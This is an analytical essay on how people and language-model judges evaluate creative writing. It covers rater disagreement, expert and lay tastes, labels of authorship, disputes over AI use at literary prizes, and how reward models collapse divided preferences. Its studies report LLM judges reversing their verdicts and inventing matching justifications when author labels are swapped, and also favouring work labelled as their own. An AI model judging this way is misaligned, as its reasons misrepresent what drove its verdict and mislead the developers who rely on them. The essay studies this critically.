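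In *Stronger Shared Taste for Natural Aesthetic Domains than for Artifacts of Human Culture* (2018), Edward Vessel and colleagues found that people agreed more about faces and natural landscapes than about architecture and artworks. A reward model for images may therefore look accurate on a test set full of faces and landscapes but poorly predict individual choices between paintings, because people share less taste in paintings.

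### Seven readers and sixty pairs of stories

Readers of fiction can show almost no measurable agreement. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests whether models trained to reason at length write deeper stories than models that aren't. The researchers used 20 premises to make 60 pairs of stories, 40 comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o and 20 comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They chose seven undergraduates in English and psychology from 70 applicants and taught them a rubric with five criteria: authenticity, empathy, engagement, the power to provoke emotion, and narrative complexity. For each pair, the readers picked a winner on every criterion and an overall favourite, without knowing which model had written which story.

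Averaged over these six questions, two readers gave the same answer 53.9% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.070. They agreed most about empathy, at 59.2% with an alpha of 0.186. They agreed on the overall favourite 51.9% of the time, with an alpha of 0.038. If a developer had collected one reader's label for each pair, a second reader would have disagreed with almost half of the labels.

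The researchers attribute the readers' disagreement to differing standards. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in only 36.7%, though leaving out any one reader moved the overall result by at most 4.1 percentage points. The readers' median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. They seemed to weigh the criteria differently. For two of them, engagement and authenticity predicted the overall choice relatively strongly, while two others gave high weight to most of the criteria. The same rubric had produced much more reliable averages in an earlier study that mixed weak and strong stories. The stories in the new pairs were close in quality, which left more room for personal preference.

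This evidence makes carelessness unlikely, but it does not show that the readers' preferences were stable, because each reader judged each pair only once. The researchers note that for six of the seven readers, the overall choice fitted at least one criterion well, with kappas between 0.47 and 0.83, and that random answers would not produce this. But a reader with a passing preference for one story could have marked it as more engaging and more authentic to match, then chosen differently a week later. The researchers also identify three pairs on which all seven readers agreed. This is only weak evidence of a shared judgment, because seven people tossing coins over 60 pairs would produce about one unanimous result on any single question.

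By the formula for panels, it would take about 120 readers who agree this little to produce an average rating with a reliability of 0.9. That average would describe the population of readers well but would be a poor guide to what any one of them likes.

A group of language-model judges favoured the reasoning model in 98.3% of pairs, compared with 55.2% of the human votes. In the DeepSeek pairs, they chose the reasoning model 95% of the time, although the readers leaned the other way. The judges scored each story separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the higher score as a preference. The average gap in the DeepSeek pairs was only about 0.2 points, so a small but consistent lean can produce nearly unanimous choices. A developer who saw only those choices would not know that readers were divided.

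### Experts who cannot state their criteria

Experts can change their scores when they judge the same work again. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine specialists in language technology and the IT industry who scored business proposals. The proposals were not literary, but the experts judged their innovativeness as well as more factual matters. When the experts scored some of the proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. The paper does not report how many scores this covers, and there could have been as few as eight, since the percentages are all multiples of one eighth. A one-point change may also leave the ranking of two proposals unchanged. Still, a model that reproduced the experts' first scores perfectly would have differed from most of their later ones.

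Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria, then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, score as each expert did. Before any adjustment, the model matched the expert's score 2% to 34% of the time, depending on the expert. The team then edited the model's parameters using a few scored examples and a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's stated criteria to this description lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points, and raised it for one.

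One explanation is that experts can apply a standard they cannot fully put into words. Another is that they filled in the questionnaire after scoring and may have rationalised their earlier decisions. The method could also be at fault, since the team tested one small model and one editing technique, which may be bad at using written criteria. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who replaces experts with a rubric those experts wrote should first check that it reproduces their verdicts. The check matters most for qualities like originality, because across the experts and stages of editing, the model matched only 4% of scores for innovativeness, compared with 36% for technical validity.

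### When the choice of judge reverses the ranking

Disagreement within a group makes a reward noisy, while a systematic difference between groups can lead the reward to favor opposite texts depending on which group judges them. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* by giving the same pairs of texts to trained writers and general readers. A 2026 revision enlarged the sample of general readers.

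The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They imitated 50 admired authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. For each author, three writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage, and recreated that passage in up to 450 words. They had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt.

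For 30 of the authors, all living, the team then fine-tuned (further trained) a separate GPT-4o model on the author's complete works, leaving out the passage the model would have to recreate. Each model wrote one excerpt, which the team compared with the three human imitations of the same author, making another 90 pairs.

Three experts and about 20 general readers judged every pair. The experts were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 graduates born in the United States or Britain. The team recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Nobody was told which excerpt came from a machine. In one task, readers chose the better-written excerpt. In the other, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. Readers had to explain their choices, and the team screened out people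 who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations.

The table gives the estimated probability that a reader chose the AI excerpt.

| AI excerpt | Quality: experts | Quality: general readers | Style: experts | Style: general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 19.3% | 62.1% | 32.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructions only | 43.3% | 59.7% | 38.0% | 54.1% |
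| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | 19.3% | 50.3% | 16.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the author | 57.8% | 69.9% | 74.1% | 80.3% |

Before GPT-4o was fine-tuned, the experts thought its writing clearly worse than the human writers', while the general readers thought it better. A Bradley–Terry model of their choices put GPT-4o's excerpts about 1.4 points below the human ones on average for the experts, and about 0.5 points above for the general readers. Training on one group's choices would therefore discourage the kind of prose that training on the other's would encourage. The experts also markedly preferred Claude to GPT-4o, whereas the general readers rated the two about equally, with GPT-4o slightly ahead.

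After fine-tuning, both groups favoured the AI, the general readers by a wider margin. The experts' probability of choosing GPT-4o for quality rose from 19.3% to 57.8%, and the general readers' from 62.1% to 69.9%. The experts' change would be smaller if measured from Claude, which began at 43.3% without any fine-tuning. The comparison is also imperfect because the figures from before fine-tuning cover all 50 authors and those from after it cover only 30.

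The paper's headline numbers are odds ratios, which can make these preferences sound stronger than they are. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which in a two-way choice squares the ordinary odds. After fine-tuning, experts judging quality had a 57.8% chance of choosing the AI excerpt. That means odds of about 1.37 to 1, and squaring 1.37 gives roughly the reported ratio of 1.87. By the same arithmetic, the experts' "eight-fold" preference for human writing before fine-tuning corresponds to choosing the human excerpt about 73% of the time.

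The experts agreed with one another about quality far more than the general readers did. Their kappa was 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 afterwards, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the general readers. After fine-tuning, the experts' choices were split fairly evenly between human and machine, 58 to 42, but a kappa of 0.67 means that two experts picked the same excerpt from a pair about 84% of the time. Two general readers matched about 63% of the time, and their shared lean towards the AI would by itself produce 58%. Their votes are therefore evidence of a broad preference for the machine's versions, but much weaker evidence of which of its excerpts were good.

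Some of the paper's results mainly reflect general readers' judgments. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that readers preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing for 28 of the 30 authors, but they pool 63 general readers' verdicts with nine experts' verdicts for each author, so general readers account for seven-eighths of the weight.

Majority votes can also distort the results. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) counted one majority verdict per pair from the same 28 experts and one from 131 lay judges. Before fine-tuning, the human excerpt won 82.7% of pairs among the experts, compared with about 73% when each vote counts separately. After fine-tuning, the AI won 62.2% of pairs among the experts and 68.9% among the lay judges, which is not a statistically significant difference with 90 pairs. The larger sample of general readers later showed that the two groups still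 differed.

### What the two groups look for

The judges' reasons help explain the reversal. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges tended to praise writing that flowed well, was organised and easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without saying why. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and more often pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's perspective, the characters' inner lives, imagery and rhythm, and objected to repetition and overwriting. Two experts who compared imitations of Annie Ernaux independently faulted the same excerpt for explaining too much.

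One pair of excerpts imitated Tony Tulathimutte, whose characters think in internet slang. An expert preferred the excerpt with the more idiosyncratic voice because the slang made the character believable. A lay judge had to reread that excerpt and preferred the other for its simple language. Both judges noticed the same feature but valued it differently, so reading more carefully would probably not have made them agree.

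Before fine-tuning, the detection software that Chakrabarty and colleagues used identified 97% of the AI excerpts as machine-written. Experts chose excerpts less often when the software scored them as more machine-like, but general readers did not mark such excerpts down. After fine-tuning, the software identified only 3%. Clichés explained about 16% of the link between the software's scores and the experts' choices before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterwards. Most of the link remains unexplained. Experts may have disliked other features of machine prose, or they may have guessed that a machine had written an excerpt and marked it down for that reason.

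An earlier result on poetry fits the same pattern. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked non-expert readers to rate poems by famous poets and poems that ChatGPT had written in those poets' styles. They report that readers preferred ChatGPT's poems, which they suggest were easier to understand. The model is now several generations old, and the study had no expert panel, so it cannot show whether trained readers would have reversed the ranking.

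*The Reader Is the Metric* (2025), by Guillermo Marco and colleagues, combined five datasets from earlier studies, covering 1,471 stories and 101 judges. The researchers measured 17 features of each story and estimated which ones best predicted a favourable verdict from each judge. The judges fell into two broad groups. One, mainly non-experts, gave most weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mainly experts, cared more about how themes developed, how rhetoric varied and how feeling changed over the story. Studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether AI writes well may therefore disagree mainly because they asked different kinds of judges. Both groups included exceptions, so a degree is only a rough guide to a judge's standard.

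### Experts or the audience?

Experts have more practice in judging and comparing works, two of the qualities that Hume required of a true judge. They have read enough to recognise a phrase as stale when other readers find it fresh. This matters for a system that will write millions of texts, because its users will see the phrase repeatedly. Experts can also point to the lines that support a verdict, so others can check it.

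The writers' higher agreement also supports their judgments, but less than it first appears. All 28 lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35, and most had been through similar programmes. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared training, and a panel of critics from another country or generation might agree just as closely on a different ranking.

The style task gives better evidence that the experts have a skill and not only a taste. Readers saw the original passage and were asked which excerpt resembled it more, not which they preferred. Before fine-tuning, the experts' kappa was 0.58 and the general readers' only 0.10. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement among general readers because tastes are diverse, but that is a weaker explanation when the question is about resemblance. Some general readers probably could not tell which excerpt was closer, or did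 not look hard enough.

Experts can also depart from their own standards. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them pairs in which they had preferred a machine's excerpt to a colleague's. One said she had been looking mainly for readability, and worried that she had chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. Others lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing. The writers expressed these doubts after learning who wrote what, so their second judgment was not neutral. Still, the interviews suggest that a paid expert judging a batch of ten pairs may judge more like a general reader than her training would suggest.

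The case for using general readers as judges is that most books are written for them. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their graduates as broadly representative of the public that buys books. Levinson's question of why critics' enjoyment should matter to anyone else applies directly to general readers. A system trained only on expert verdicts could end up writing for the few people who read like its judges.

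But a crowd recruited online is not necessarily the audience for a particular kind of writing. People on Prolific read the excerpts for pay, and many would never have chosen to read the author being imitated. One lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long. Wallace is famous for his long sentences, and someone who asks a model for a passage in his style presumably wants them. A developer who thinks the audience should judge that passage would need the verdicts of people who read Wallace by choice, whether or not they have a degree in writing.

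## What happens to a verdict when the judge knows who made the work

Nobody told the readers in Chakrabarty's experiments which excerpts came from a machine, though some of the experts may have guessed. In ordinary life, people usually know or believe something about who made a work, and that belief can change their verdict of the same work. This is an attribution effect. Raymond Gibbs and colleagues found one in 1991, when they showed people metaphorical statements and said that either famous twentieth-century poets or a computer program had written them. People found the statements more meaningful and understood them faster when told that poets had written them. If developers train a system on verdicts like these, part of the reward may come from the name attached to a work.

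### One bus journey in thirty styles

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story ninety-nine times, in styles that include a sonnet, a telegram and Cockney. A man boards a bus, argues with another passenger and later gets fashion advice from a friend. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used GPT-4 to produce rival versions of 30 of the exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation. For each, they gave the model Queneau's plainest telling with a brief instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction, and removed only stock introductory phrases from the output.

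The judges were 556 people recruited through Prolific and 13 language models. For each pair, they read a description of the style and the plain version of the story, then chose the passage that captured the style better. Because the question was only about style, a reader could find one passage more Cockney and still enjoy the other more.

Each person judged five pairs under one of three conditions. In the blind condition, the passages were called A and B, and the task didn't mention AI. With true labels, Queneau's passage was labeled "Human-written, by Queneau", along with the translator's name, and GPT-4's was labeled "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". With reversed labels, the two writers' names were swapped. The models judged the same pairs under the same conditions, three times each.

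The table shows how often judges chose the machine's passage. Its last row comes from a second experiment with more machine writers.

| Judges | Blind | True labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, judging 14 machine writers | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

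Haverals and Martin measure bias as the rate at which judges preferred GPT-4's writing under reversed labels minus the rate under true labels. The difference is 13.7 points for people (61.5 − 47.8) and 34.3 points for models (64.1 − 29.8), two and a half times as large. Both labels change at once, so the figure combines any advantage from being called human with any penalty for being called a machine. Compared with the blind condition, true labels lowered GPT-4's rate by 7.5 points among people and 19.6 among models, while reversed labels raised it by 6.2 and 14.7.

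The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough idea of how this could affect a reward. Suppose labeling a passage as human-written raises its score by a fixed amount relative to labeling it as AI-written. That amount is half the difference between the log-odds of choosing GPT-4's passage under reversed labels and under true labels, or about 0.28 for people and 0.72 for models. If two passages were otherwise equally good, people would then choose the one labeled as human-written 57% of the time, and models 67% of the time.

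People took about 116 seconds to reach a verdict without labels and about 90 with them, so some may have used the label as a shortcut. The human label named the author and his translator, so readers may have deferred to a literary reputation more than to human authorship. Haverals and Martin tested this on the models by replacing the labels, first with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI", then with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and found a bias of similar size each time. They did not repeat the test on people, so prestige could still explain part of the 13.7 points. Familiarity with the book probably doesn't explain it, since only 8% of participants had read it and the result held without the readers who knew it.

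All 13 models showed a larger bias than the people did. Measured by Cohen's h, which gives the size of the difference between two proportions, the bias was 0.28 for people, 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick and 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and some may have recognised Queneau's famous text even without a label.

### Fourteen writers, fourteen judges

Something in GPT-4's prose might have made judges unusually sensitive to labels. In the second experiment, 14 models each wrote all 30 exercises, and each model then judged all 420 results against Queneau's versions under all three conditions. The bias was 25.8 points overall. It ranged from −6.7 to 70 points across pairs of judge and writer, and was rarely negative.

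Haverals and Martin suspect that models learn this deference partly from preference training, which rewards them for agreeing with people, and partly from text that criticizes AI writing. Both explanations are plausible, but neither experiment compares a model before and after preference training, so neither shows where the bias came from.

### When the reasons change sides

After each choice, the models wrote a short explanation. The second experiment produced 5,846 cases in which one judge explained its verdict on the same two passages under both true and reversed labels. In 32.5% of them, the judge chose a different passage when the labels changed. The models ran without random sampling, so sampling chance did not cause these changes. Given the net shift of 25.8 points, roughly nine in ten of the changes must have favored the passage labeled as human.

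In the Cockney exercise from the first experiment, the models' reasons changed along with their choices. Wright's translation spells out the accent so heavily that readers may have to say it aloud to follow it. GPT-4 mostly used ordinary spelling and added words such as "bloke" and "geezer". The models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs with true labels and in 35 of 39 with reversed labels. People's choices moved by only 11.6 points. When Wright's version was labeled as human work, models praised its phonetic spelling as a deep commitment to the accent. When it was labeled as AI work, Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible", and Mistral Medium 3 found GPT-4's version more natural.

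The lipogram, a text that must avoid the letter e, is a clearer test than the Cockney passage, because written Cockney has no fixed standard and both sets of the models' reasons could be called reasonable. Wright's lipogram never uses the letter, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. The models still chose GPT-4's version in 23 of 36 runs when it was labelled as human, compared with 11 of 38 when it was labelled correctly. The reason GPT-4o mini gave was that the passage effectively left out the letter. People chose the faulty version less often under reversed labels (6 of 33) than under true ones (12 of 31), though with so few people this difference could be chance.

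Haverals and Martin sorted the models' arguments into six criteria: obeying a formal rule, particular words and spellings, natural voice, clarity, novelty, and fit with the genre. They counted a reversal when a model used the same criterion to favour one passage under true labels and the other under reversed labels. When a criterion appeared in both explanations, arguments about rules, wording and genre reversed about 30% of the time, those about natural voice about 25%, novelty 13% and clarity 9%. For every criterion, at least 85% of the reversals favoured whichever passage carried the human label.

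Three language models did this sorting without seeing the labels. Two researchers tested the scheme on 98 pairs of explanations. Their agreement on whether an argument was present was higher for formal rules (kappa 0.71) than for novelty (0.27), so the figure for novelty is less reliable.

The reversals are weaker evidence about how the models decide. A judge that switches to the other passage has to justify the new choice, and reversals appeared in 96% of the cases where the choice changed and in about 1% of the rest. The label may have determined the choice directly, with the criteria added afterwards. A generative reward model writes its reasons before its verdict, so the result may not fully apply to it. But a developer who checks a judge by reading its explanations still has reason to worry, because each one can look sensible on its own.

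### Shared credit and "your own" work

A label can also attribute a work to a person and a machine together. Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, used ChatGPT to generate three Italian children's stories in the style of Roald Dahl. They presented each story to four models as the work of a human, an AI or both together. Each model filled in a questionnaire 100 times for every combination of story and label, making 3,600 questionnaires in total.

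On a seven-point scale for beauty, the models gave the stories an average of 5.34 when they were labelled as human work, 4.92 when labelled as AI work and 5.25 when labelled as joint work. On a five-point scale for whether the story could win a literary prize, the averages were 3.09 for the human label, 2.35 for the AI label and 2.71 for the joint label. The labels made little difference to yes-or-no questions about content, such as whether the story contained violence. Rospocher and colleagues suggest that such questions leave less room for subjective judgment.

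The question about prizes is a poor test of prejudice. A competition may exclude machine-written entries, so a model that predicts an AI's story will do worse could be correct about juries. The difference in beauty ratings is harder to explain this way. The 3,600 questionnaires also give less evidence than 3,600 independent ones would, because they come from repeated runs of four models on three stories.

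Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and had them judge selections of story ingredients instead of prose. Each of ten models made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. Because every model chose from the same sentences, a judge could not recognise its own phrasing.

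Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how severe each judge was. They also had to exclude two judges that, for each quality, put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring numbers. The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, whether or not it was true.

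Judges scored one selection at a time, so Chae and colleagues could compare each labelled score with the earlier blind one and see whether the label had raised or lowered it. Six judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably did only the first, and GPT-5.5 only the second. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more for work labelled as another model's. These results are compatible with the models' deference to human authors, because no label in this experiment mentioned a human.

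In a further test on research proposals, the "own" label raised novelty scores but lowered feasibility scores, so it doesn't simply make a judge favour its own work. If a developer combined the two scores, the label's effect on the total would depend on their weights.

### Pictures and music

Experiments on pictures and music mostly find the same preference for human makers. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people paintings that were all made by AI but randomly labelled as human-created or AI-created. People rated the paintings labelled human-created higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. In a follow-up, the label's effect on liking and beauty ratings varied with how much of a story people saw in a painting and how much effort they thought had gone into it.

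Rebecca Chamberlain and colleagues (2018), in *Putting the Art in Artificial*, also found a bias against computer-made art, but it reversed when people could watch robots drawing. The robots were still machines, so the label alone cannot explain the original bias. Viewers may have been responding to how they imagined the picture was made, or to being unable to imagine it.

With music, the effect depended on the genre. In *AI Composer Bias* (2023), Daniel Shank and colleagues told listeners that either a person or an AI had composed an excerpt. The label made no difference to how much they liked electronic music, but they liked classical music less when they thought an AI had composed it. The researchers suggest that electronic music already sounds like something a machine might make. A developer therefore cannot measure the effect of a label once and correct every verdict by the same amount.

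### Is it bias?

Calling these effects a bias assumes that the verdict should not depend on who made the work. That assumption is safe for the lipogram, because knowing who wrote a text doesn't change which letters it contains. It is fairly safe for the other style exercises, although a judge who knows little Cockney might reasonably treat a respected translator's name as evidence that her version is the better match. Philosophers disagree about whether the maker is relevant to a work's beauty or worth.

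The best-known argument for judging only the text is W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley's *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946). They argue that critics usually cannot find out what a poet intended, and should not judge a poem's success by that intention even if they could. They compare a poem to a pudding or a machine, which people judge by whether it works, and they hold that a published poem belongs to the public whose language it uses. The essay doesn't discuss language models, but its reasoning extends easily to them. If a poem's success doesn't depend on the poet's plan, a poem written without a plan should not fail for that reason.

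Denis Dutton took the opposite side in *Artistic Crimes* (1979), an essay on forgery. He argued that every work of art is partly a performance, and that admiring it means admiring what somebody achieved in particular circumstances. A forgery misrepresents that achievement. In the 1930s Han van Meegeren passed off his own paintings as Vermeers, and the critics who praised them credited a seventeenth-century painter with something he had never done. When the truth came out, their opinion had to change even though the paintings were the same. On this view, someone who thinks less of a story after learning that a machine wrote it may be correcting a mistake about what was achieved.

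Dutton's view therefore makes the usual experiment ambiguous. People who see a machine's painting under a false human label and rate it highly may be reasoning well from false information. An appeal to achievement would still not excuse two mistakes. One is letting the maker's name affect the answer to a question that isn't about achievement, such as whether a passage sounds Cockney. The other is misdescribing the work. A judge can say without contradiction that a story is vivid but that a machine deserves little credit for it. If the same judge calls the imagery vivid under one name and muddled under another, achievement alone does not explain the change.

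Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) argues that even the qualities people perceive in a work can depend on how they classify it. He imagines a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* that bulge from the wall in different ways. People there would see Picasso's picture as a flat guernica. They would notice its flatness, which viewers used to paintings overlook because it is standard. They might therefore find the picture cold or lifeless, while viewers used to paintings find it violent.

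According to Walton, a category is more likely to be correct for a work if the work has many of the category's standard features, if the work is better when seen that way, if the maker intended it, and if the category was established in the maker's society. The last two depend on history, so a judge cannot always find the right category from the work alone. But Walton also requires that people can perceive whether a work belongs to a category. "Lipogram" (a text that avoids a particular letter) meets this requirement, but "machine-written" does not if readers cannot tell machine prose from human prose.

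### What to tell the judges

On Wimsatt and Beardsley's view, developers should collect verdicts without telling judges who made the work. They can test a model judge by swapping the author labels on a sample of pairs and checking whether its choices change. Hiding the names may not be enough with human judges, because suspicious readers will guess who made the work. Asking for their guesses after the verdict would at least show how often suspicion and dislike occur together.

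Dutton's view seems to favour telling judges who made the work, since they cannot otherwise assess the achievement. That makes sense for a museum or a prize. But training can change only what the policy writes, and no change to the text turns a machine's output into a human achievement.

This becomes a practical problem when a dataset mixes human and machine works. Suppose judges see the makers' names but the reward model is given only the texts. The reward model will then tend to assign the extra credit for human authorship to features that distinguish human texts from machine ones, perhaps a rougher rhythm or an odd detail, and a policy trained on its scores will learn to produce them. If those features accounted for the whole 0.28 points estimated for people, a policy trained with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of a text having them by exp(2.8), or about 16. With the 0.72 points estimated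 for models, the factor would be about 1,300. Someone who agrees with Dutton should dislike this result as much as anyone, because it rewards the policy for imitating signs of an achievement that never happened.

A developer with verdicts from judges who knew who made each work could give the reward model the author label as a separate input, then use the same label for every output it scores in training. If the label only adds a constant to the score, that constant cancels when the algorithm compares outputs. It also cancels when the judge knows that every work in a comparison comes from the policy. But the label might also change which features the judge values, and then the judge could rank several AI-labelled stories differently than if they were unlabelled. Haverals and Martin always compared a passage labelled human with one labelled AI, so their results don't show whether this happens.

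Walton's argument supports telling judges what kind of work they are reading but not who wrote it. Someone comparing two lipograms needs to know they are lipograms, or the strange phrasing will look like incompetence. A judge of a story in Trinidadian English may need to know the tradition it belongs to. Developers would have to choose these descriptions carefully, since calling a bad story "experimental fiction" could make judges overrate it as much as a famous name would.

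### The Commonwealth and Caine prizes

Two literary disputes in 2026 show how widely verdicts can differ when people disagree about who or what wrote a story. Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian writer, won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove", which the literary magazine Granta published online in May. According to KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI*, the regional judge praised its language as precise and richly evocative. Readers mocked lines such as "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink", and one compared the story to a parody of writing-programme fiction.

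An early accuser wrote in the New Statesman that he was certain within a few sentences that he was reading GPT. He objected to similes that seem to make sense until you think about them, and he did not think the story was particularly good. Pangram, a program that tries to detect AI writing, classed the whole text as machine-generated.

Nazir denies using AI. He says a health condition makes long spells at a desk difficult, so he dictates almost everything into his phone, according to The Indian Express's *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026). The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed all five regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It concluded that no winner had used AI to write a story, The Indian Express reported in *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review*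 (2026). The foundation then named Nazir the overall winner, and the chair of the judges, the novelist Louise Doughty, called his story original and deeply moving. Granta ended its partnership with the prize.

In October the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter", about a family during Zimbabwe's economic collapse. Days later Vauhini Vara reported in The Atlantic that Pangram had classed the story as AI-generated. Kundizeza denied it. *African writing award probe finds 'no evidence' winning story was AI generated* (Fleming, 2026) describes the review that followed. The organisers interviewed the author, the judges and the journal that had first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of Kundizeza's drafts. In November the organisers announced that a human had written the story and that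 the award stood.

Detectors make mistakes, and *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) calls them unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. Some African writers complained that accusations of AI use fall mainly on authors who aren't white. Vara told the BBC that the detector rated the story of every earlier Caine winner she had tested as fully human. That is some evidence against a general bias towards flagging African prose, but the prize has had only about 25 earlier winners, and a detector that wrongly flagged 3% of human stories would clear all 25 almost half the time. Reports differ on whether Pangram had flagged earlier Commonwealth winners. The New Statesman essay mentions two from 2025, while The Indian Express cites a Pangram scientist as saying there were none.

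Nazir's case is weaker evidence than Haverals and Martin's experiment, because nobody assigned the jury its belief in a human author, or the public its disbelief, at random. Some readers may have suspected a machine because they already disliked the similes. The jury and the people who comment on social media probably also had different tastes to begin with. The Caine dispute is weaker evidence still, because people argued mostly about who wrote the story and much less about whether it was good. The inquiries addressed authorship too, so clearing Nazir does not establish whether comparing a girl's smile to sunrise over a sink is good writing.

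Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, reports that the prize will now require a declaration about AI from publishers who submit stories and from all shortlisted writers. If future judges see those declarations before they choose a winner, they will be reading labelled work.

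## What a single reward does with divided tastes

Judges can still disagree when the makers' names are hidden. Ruth would still rank the spare story about the widower first and Martin the ornate one, but a standard reward model has to give each story a single score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats fitting a reward model as a kind of election and analyses it with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. A developer who fits a reward model is choosing a voting rule, even if they think of the fitting as measurement.

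### Different populations behind one percentage

Suppose again that 70% of verdicts favour the spare story. Every reader might lean mildly towards it and choose it seven times in ten. Alternatively, 70% of readers might choose it every time, while the other 30% always choose the ornate one. If the form does not allow ties, 40% of readers might firmly prefer the spare story while the other 60% have no preference and choose at random.

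| Population | Verdicts for the spare story | Readers who would repeat their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans mildly | 70% | 58% |
| Two firm camps | 70% | 100% |
| 40% firm, 60% indifferent | 70% | 70% |

If the developer asks each reader once, all three populations produce the same data, so the spare story gets the same 0.85 lead that poem 1 had over poem 2. With β at 0.1, training then almost eliminates the ornate story. This does little harm where everyone leans mildly, because no reader cares much, but where there are two firm camps, three readers in ten almost never get the story they would always have chosen.

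*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that anonymous choices between two options cannot identify which kind of disagreement produced them, however good the estimator is. Such data therefore cannot settle whether a lasting disagreement deserves to be preserved, and the paper does not claim that every one does.

Collecting more information from each person can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to recover how preferences vary across a population. The time a person takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. But the usual loss adds up verdicts regardless of who gave them, so a developer who collects this information and then fits an ordinary reward model gets the same 0.85.

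### The safe text wins

For example, suppose a request produces a plain text A, a lyrical text B and a safe text C, and readers rank them as follows.

| Share of readers | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | C | B |
| 40% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | A | B |
| 10% | C | B | A |

C beats A by 60 to 40, because the lyrical camp and the readers who put C first all prefer it to A. C also beats B by 60 to 40, and A and B tie. The Bradley–Terry model fits all three results exactly if A and B have equal scores and C's score is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.405.

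Training with β at 0.1 multiplies C's odds against each of the other two texts by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. If the starting model writes the three texts equally often, the trained model writes C with probability 58/(58 + 1 + 1), or about 97%, though only 20% of readers rank it first. The other two texts share the remaining 3%.

A developer who checked the reward model would find nothing wrong, because its predicted win rates are perfect. A population without camps would produce the same win rates if every reader chose C over either rival six times in ten.

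The example assumes firm rankings, unlimited verdicts and training that reaches the exact solution. The 97% also depends on the starting model and β. If β were 1, the policy would write C only 43% of the time. If the starting model wrote C 2% of the time and split the rest equally between A and B, training with β at 0.1 would raise C's share to about 54%.

### Is C a fair compromise?

C has a good claim to win because it beats each rival in a head-to-head vote and no reader ranks it last. If the policy always wrote A, half of the readers would get their least favourite text. A committee choosing one text to carve on a public monument could reasonably pick C.

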